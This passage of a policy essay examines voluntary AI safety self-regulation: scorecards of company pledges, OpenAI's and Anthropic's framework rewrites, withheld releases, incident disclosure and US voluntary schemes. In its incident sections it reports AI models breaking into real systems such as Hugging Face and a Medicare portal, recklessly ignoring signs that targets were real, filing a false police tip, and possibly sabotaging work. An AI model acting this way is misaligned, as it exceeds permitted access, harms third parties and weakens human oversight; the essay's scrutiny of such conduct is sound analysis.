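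At first, the body Hassabis proposes would look much more like CAISI's existing voluntary testing than like FINRA. Later, its tests would become a licence to release, which would no longer be light-touch regulation. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were ready, which matters a great deal when the companies pay for the body. The reviews also come before release, so a model that a company uses only internally could escape them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

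Finance also shows the risk of starting with voluntary regulation. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after Bear Stearns and others badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King summarises later research, lists three features of effective schemes: pressure from outside the industry, impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. The nuclear case suggests several more.

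| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check each company | No | Yes | Partly, mostly by agreement |
| Failing a check is costly | No | Yes | Rarely |
| An accident at one company hurts all | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Companies compete little | No | Yes | No |
| Few companies | No, about 180 | Yes, 22 today | Yes |
| Agreed measure of results | Yes, for emissions | Yes | No |

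Frontier AI clearly meets only one of these conditions, the small number of companies. The easiest condition to add would be a consequence for failing a check. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to hear about failed tests, and the company must be obliged to fix the problem.

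An industry group would struggle to impose that obligation because, as King and Lenox note, antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. Hassabis suggests that the standards body might even coordinate a slowdown among developers, which would probably need clear legal backing.

The lack of an agreed way to measure safety is harder to fix. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had failed only because the law made factories report their emissions. An AI developer can publish how many dangerous requests its model refused in a test, but nobody knows how well that number predicts a catastrophe. Self-regulation in AI could therefore fail as Responsible Care did without anyone being able to show it.

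Having few companies makes agreement easier, but if one of four leading developers stays out, a large part of the frontier is outside the scheme. Unlike a utility in Pennsylvania, which loses no customers to a reactor in China, an American AI developer may well lose some to a Chinese model.

Speed is another concern. INPO took about nine years to establish its authority at Peach Bottom, and the reactors it inspected changed little between visits. An AI developer inspected on INPO's two-year schedule could release several generations of models between inspections.

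## Scored audits of companies' safety pledges

There is no agreed measure of safety, so people who check AI companies' promises mostly score what the companies publish. The scores depend heavily on the scorer's standard. One group of researchers gave OpenAI 83%, and another gave it 33%.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

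The commitments included no test of whether a company had kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore split each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators based on its original wording, for a total of 30. They looked for evidence in documents the 16 companies published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

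The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government, and only those two had tested for every danger the commitments listed. This is roughly consistent with the incentive argument, since companies did best on reporting capabilities, which also advertises their models.

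### How one commitment becomes a score

The third commitment covers the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues made each of its three parts an indicator. The company must keep the weights in a secure environment, and general cloud security doesn't count. It must run a programme to detect employees who might steal them. It must also limit access to people who need the weights for their jobs, and limits on access to data or code don't count.

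| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Programme to detect insider threats | No | Yes | No | No |
| Access only for staff who need it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

OpenAI got its points for research environments built to protect model weights and for an internal system that controls who can access them. Anthropic described an insider-risk programme and several protections for weights, but its published rules on access didn't mention weights specifically. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but hadn't shown that it had done so.

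Across all 16 companies, this makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Palantir, which doesn't appear to develop frontier models. For that reason, the study's detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23%. Both averages appear in the paper. The zeros for Meta and Stability AI are also less alarming than they look, because both companies let anyone download the weights of their main models and so need to protect them only until release.

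Default points matter more for the commitment to mark AI-generated content. A company whose main model produced no sound or images got all four points automatically, and 14 of the 16 companies received full marks. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall from 53% to 47%.

Wang and colleagues scored at least one commitment too strictly. The companies had promised either to set up rewards for reporting flaws in their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing reward scheme. The scoring treated these options as two separate indicators, so a company that kept its promise by doing one got only half marks. The average score for this commitment was 34%, but it would have been 50% if either option had been enough for full marks.

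### What the scores can't show

A company that protects its model weights perfectly but discloses nothing about how it does so scores zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises very publicly and say they support transparency. They accept that publishing every detail of security could help a thief. But at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could say more without putting their weights at risk.

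That reply is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't make a zero evidence of bad security. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, and those zeros are much better evidence of a broken promise, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract reports.

High scores, by contrast, can overstate how well a company keeps its pledges. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also doubt that promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

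The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because Wang and colleagues, unlike King and Lenox, scored only companies that had signed, and only once. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would mean that the companies most willing to promise had the least to change. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment, partly to show what they wouldn't have done without the pledge.

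### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with a published framework. When SaferAI, another non-profit, checked, six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM and Samsung also signed but are on neither list.

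A stricter test by the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found lower compliance. Just after the deadline, most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which are both on METR's list. A company can publish a framework that omits some of what it promised, and xAI didn't release its final version until that August.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also scored the content of all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase like "we may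 consider".

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard is strong enough or notice when a company lowers its standards. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of danger it hadn't already listed, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

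Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these low marks reflect a demanding standard. More usefully, they also compare the marks with what companies have already put in writing. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it hard to argue that any particular provision is impossible, though it doesn't prove that one company could manage all of them at once.

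The SaferAI scores measure companies' written promises without testing whether those promises are any good. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. It could also ignore its framework, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. SaferAI may also have a conflict of interest, since it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. These scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

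### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on much more than their frameworks, using evidence the institute collected up to June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's 37 indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, results on safety benchmarks, whistleblower protection, military work and lobbying. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and they could weigh the indicators as they liked. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

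Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling models that match or exceed human abilities, and none got more than a D+. The reviewers criticised the four leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

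Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it was only about 0.02 points short of another C+.

The index partly rewards openness, including towards the institute. The institute sent every company a survey and used the replies as evidence, and replying is itself one of the indicators. The five companies that replied ranked highest. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but fifth-placed Z.ai beat Alibaba, which didn't reply, by only 0.01 points. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth to seventh, although the reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

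Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Someone who opposes the ban could reasonably object to counting endorsement as a safety practice. But this is only one of 37 indicators, so it can't explain why the grades are so low.

### Where the rankings agree

| Company | Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, mid-2026 |
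|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three columns, but their order is much less certain. They are one indicator apart in the White House study, where the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all the scores, and one percentage point apart in the SaferAI ratings.

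The two audits measured different things, so OpenAI's fall from 83% to 33% doesn't mean it got worse. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done at least something about each part of a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues checked how closely its written policy resembles risk management in an industry where accidents kill people. A company can therefore keep most of its promises to the White House and still commit itself to very little in its written policy.

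Differences in method also explain why Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in the SaferAI ratings but on no other scorecard. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed promises about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on noncommittal wording. Google DeepMind is well ahead on scorecards that also count safety research and published test results. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

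Different graders can rank companies differently even when they use the same criteria. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own section on safety frameworks, but its panel assigned the grades, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the change in order may not be entirely due to the graders. Anthropic got a B- in that section, which sounds much better than a score of 34%.

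The three studies all rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. All three rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute also used evidence that SaferAI had collected. If Anthropic and OpenAI are unusually good at documenting their work, they would rank highest in all three studies whether or not their models are safer.

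Outsiders can do little when companies don't disclose how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues gave most companies a zero for weight security because they found no public evidence of it. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade companies' investment in protecting their weights, because companies so rarely disclose it. Readers therefore can't tell from either scorecard which companies' weights would be easiest to steal.

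## What AI companies did when safety was costly

Audits mostly measure what companies write. Better evidence comes from cases where a company stood to lose something by keeping a promise. Judging such a case requires knowing what the company had promised, what it would have lost by keeping the promise, what it did instead, and how soon outsiders found out. Most of the recorded cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which topped the scorecards.

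### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability in biology, for example, could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For "Critical" models, it also promised safeguards during development.

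The rewrite also added an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

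OpenAI's reason for the exception is that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is convincing for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever model provides it, so a refusal from a second model accomplishes little. The reason is less convincing for dangers from the model itself, which the exception also covers. A second model that escapes its developer's control is an additional danger, however careless the first developer was.

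The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak because the rival sets the standard. If a competitor releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with only slightly stronger ones. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met it, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, stresses that the company would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. That would be valuable, though outsiders would struggle to detect an adjustment that OpenAI did not disclose.

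A conditional promise can still be useful because it can deter a rival from racing ahead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it deters only a rival who cares about the response, and OpenAI's exception also applies when the careless developer is indifferent to what OpenAI does.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

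Keeping the promise first became expensive in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its evaluators had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons, so the policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic put them in place, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It later described its own cost as reasonable.

However, Anthropic didn't keep every promise it made in 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company had said it would define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that the current policy defined which capabilities would require ASL-4. But the current policy didn't include the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. The main page listing the policy's versions didn't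 mention that Anthropic had dropped this commitment, although a comparison document linked from the page did.

The ASL-3 protections also had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters did not cover contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about who they are. But outsiders could not have known about the gap until Anthropic described it in August 2026.

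In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

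Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another argument for the change, which is that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold because crossing one triggered expensive duties.

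Anthropic kept its existing protections. For more dangerous future models, it turned many of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It also started publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report.

It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
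- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. The first promise closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

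Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first but later came to view it more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy widened it to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think openly dropping the promise to pause is better than keeping it and then using the escape clause. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and argue that a company worried about collective action should push harder for regulation.

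Honesty is a good defence of Anthropic's rewrite, but it concedes a lot, because the company that graders rank as the most careful has decided it can't promise to stop alone. Stopping alone might still help. In Gan's model, slowing down alone helps somewhat, though that depends on the other labs slowing down in response, which Anthropic evidently doesn't expect.

Anthropic also removed a safety requirement just as it was about to apply. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that it was becoming increasingly difficult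 to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold, leaving only a much higher one for AI research. It did not ignore the problem, since it published a report on the danger that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

In April Anthropic revised its policy again to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing new to rely on. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in under five months. Most of these changes were small, but an auditor checking whether Anthropic keeps its policy would first have to establish which version applied.

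### Releases that companies held back

The best example of restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic had reported that the model could find critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Anyone with access could use it to attack computers faster than their owners could repair them. By withholding the model, Anthropic gave up sales that rivals could try to win.

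Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the delay among decisions that had cost the company something, along with its strict filtering of biology questions and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

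Holding back a model can also serve a company's commercial interests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that AI companies need to raise enormous sums and that warnings about dangerous models are part of their publicity. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the model is very powerful. An immediate release could have been expensive too, if criminals had used the model and Congress or the courts had responded. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, reportedly because of their hacking abilities.

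Businesses and governments in allied countries were using those two models by then, so Anthropic hadn't kept its best work off the market for long. A delay of a few months is still useful if software companies spend it fixing flaws, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety required giving up a product for years.

OpenAI reportedly halted a release in September 2026. The halt is hard to interpret, since companies also delay products because they are slow, expensive or full of bugs. It would be strong evidence of restraint if OpenAI could have sold the product profitably but held it back because of safety test results.

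That same month Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Supporting a slowdown is easier for a company than being the first to slow down.

### How long outsiders waited to hear about incidents

During 2026, several AI models got into real computer systems or acted on real websites without permission. Disclosing such an incident can lead to bad headlines, lawsuits and new laws, so how long a company waits to tell anyone is a fairly good measure of how it behaves when honesty could hurt it.

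| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | July 2026 | Public by 22 July |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI told the government in September |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Police learned about two months later |
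| Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | Public on 14 August 2026 |

OpenAI quickly disclosed the Hugging Face breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says the incident was already under way on 9 July and the models got into Hugging Face's systems after that. OpenAI had announced the breach by 22 July, less than two weeks after the models got in. It also told the European Union's AI Office, although the law is unclear about whether it had to.

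Less reassuringly, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 9 July, in the middle of the incident. The dates alone don't show whether the company knew what was happening and released the model anyway, or didn't know because its monitoring was too slow.

Much of the press described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this draws attention away from the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Their objection seems right. It also affects how to read OpenAI's prompt admission that something dramatic had happened, because a rogue model embarrasses a company less than careless staff do.

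OpenAI was much slower in the Australian case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach took place in June and that the government heard nothing until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about this breach, and LawAI found that it did not report a May incident at RubyGems, a software package registry.

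OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face breach within two weeks but took months to tell the victim of another breach. One possible reason is that Hugging Face, a technology company, might well have found and announced the breach itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. This is only a guess from a few cases, but if it's right, companies will be least forthcoming with victims who can't detect an intrusion and so most need to be told.

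From 30 July to 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Meta reported a similar case in August. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, notes that the company told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The letter's explanation was more flattering to Anthropic than the company's later findings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

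On 9 October Anthropic added that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) called the impact minimal, but said Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a sacrifice, because models are harder to test realistically without internet access.

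In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times.

Part of that delay may reflect poor monitoring rather than reluctance, because a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't detected. The result was the same for the Philadelphia police either way, but the difference matters for light-touch regulation because a stronger duty to report would fix reluctance and do nothing about incidents the company has missed.

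### METR's review of Anthropic

The August 2026 risk report included an estimate that could trigger further obligations for Anthropic. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did between 2018 and 2024. According to the public report, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

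Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unredacted version of the report, which Anthropic gave to METR. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the report's data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

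METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a separate study, also published on 5 November, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used a different baseline period, so this isn't a direct test of the threshold. But if the pace is that hard to measure, Anthropic was overconfident in firmly saying, at 1.97, that its models had not yet crossed the threshold.

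Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report that it publishes with significant redactions, and its promises to delay in certain situations can take effect. Anthropic therefore still had an incentive to place itself just below the threshold, although the February rewrite was supposed to weaken that incentive. No evidence shows that this incentive shaped the wording, and a company trying to hide the uncertainty would be unlikely to give METR the version that spelled it out. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

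Anthropic invited METR in, and over 11 weeks METR's researchers interviewed staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Few companies in any industry would voluntarily give an outsider this access and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion while they were preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic kept control over the evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the material was commercially sensitive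 and would also give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are believable, but they favour the same redactions, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. For a shorter review of another part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Outside review had also proved useful in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public text.

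### How far to trust the record

These cases are public mostly because companies chose to publish them, so comparing companies by counting their incidents is risky. A developer that looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes ten cases will seem ten times worse than one that barely looks and publishes one. Mowshowitz, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. Punishing a company for such disclosures would discourage others from making them.

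The public record probably overrepresents restraint. A company that withholds a dangerous model has good reason to announce it, while one that skips a month of testing has little reason to say so. Some restraint also goes unreported, as when a developer quietly drops a risky project early on, but companies gain more from advertising caution than from hiding it.

With these caveats, the pattern fits the incentive argument fairly well. Anthropic installed the ASL-3 protections when the burden was reasonable, and gave up its promise to pause before circumstances required a pause. OpenAI wrote in advance an exception it could use if rivals were careless. Neither company abandoned safety, and the Mythos delay shows that a developer will sometimes forgo revenue when no law requires it. But these sacrifices were mostly limited in time or amount, whereas the losses from pausing while rivals continued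 would have had no obvious limit. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a voluntary promise should therefore ask what is the most a company might have to give up to keep it.

AI companies differ as much in the access they give outside reviewers as in the restraint they show. METR could correct the understatement in Anthropic's August estimate within twelve weeks because Anthropic had shared its files. METR's study covered no other developer, so a similar understatement elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

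## How voluntary schemes differ from binding light rules

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. American developers now work under two federal schemes that carry no penalty for noncompliance, and under state and European laws that penalize violations. These schemes and laws differ in who must act, who checks, what the public can read and the penalty for a breach.

### The June order and the August framework

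The Trump administration reportedly considered compulsory reviews of advanced models before dropping the idea. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, saying parts of the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the models go to "trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together for early access. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does, but their access before the trusted partners get it could last as little as one day.

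The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Neither skill with biological weapons nor a tendency to escape human control counts towards that threshold. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret criteria, and that the public gets no chance to comment on them. Keeping test questions private makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason is much weaker for the rest of the arrangement, which was then kept secret too.

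In early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework written under the order. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

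One reported provision, stricter than most voluntary schemes, would require the developer to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit its own employees' access. This would partly address the gap in Hassabis's proposal, which would let a company use an unreleased model internally without any review.

Outsiders can't check whether a company is following an unpublished document, whereas Wang and colleagues could score companies against the wording of the 2023 White House commitments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Ropes & Gray also expects that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary terms. If that happens, developers would face some of the pressure of a licensing system but have no published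 criteria to meet, and officials would still have no legal power to block a dangerous release.

### The September accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. This text is public, and it is short. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, counts 308 words. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

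1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

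Under the accord, a company picks its own auditor, who checks only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes between reviewing whether a company follows its safety policy and reviewing whether the policy is good enough. The accord's audit doesn't cover the second question, so a company that designs a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests passes if the filter catches half.

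The White House accord with major AI developers doesn't oblige anyone to publish an audit or tell the government about a bad one, and it has no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A bad audit under the accord goes to the company's own board, whereas a bad grade from INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, raises a utility's insurance bill.

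The signatories probably promised more than they already do, although AI Central argues otherwise. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audits, and xAI may have to build a proper safety team to keep its commitments.

The accord might also make a law easier to pass. Its signatories accept that governments may eventually want to turn these steps into legal requirements, and they called the controls "critical to ensuring a safe future", so they would find it awkward to oppose a bill requiring those controls. AI Central also sees a danger in this, because six large companies would have written rules that suit their own organisations and burden smaller ones.

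### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American agency that acts against false advertising. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce the 2023 White House commitments made by seven companies. A company that publicly makes a voluntary promise and breaks it may be deceiving consumers. The FTC has brought many such cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It also considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary person, so vague wording offers only limited protection.

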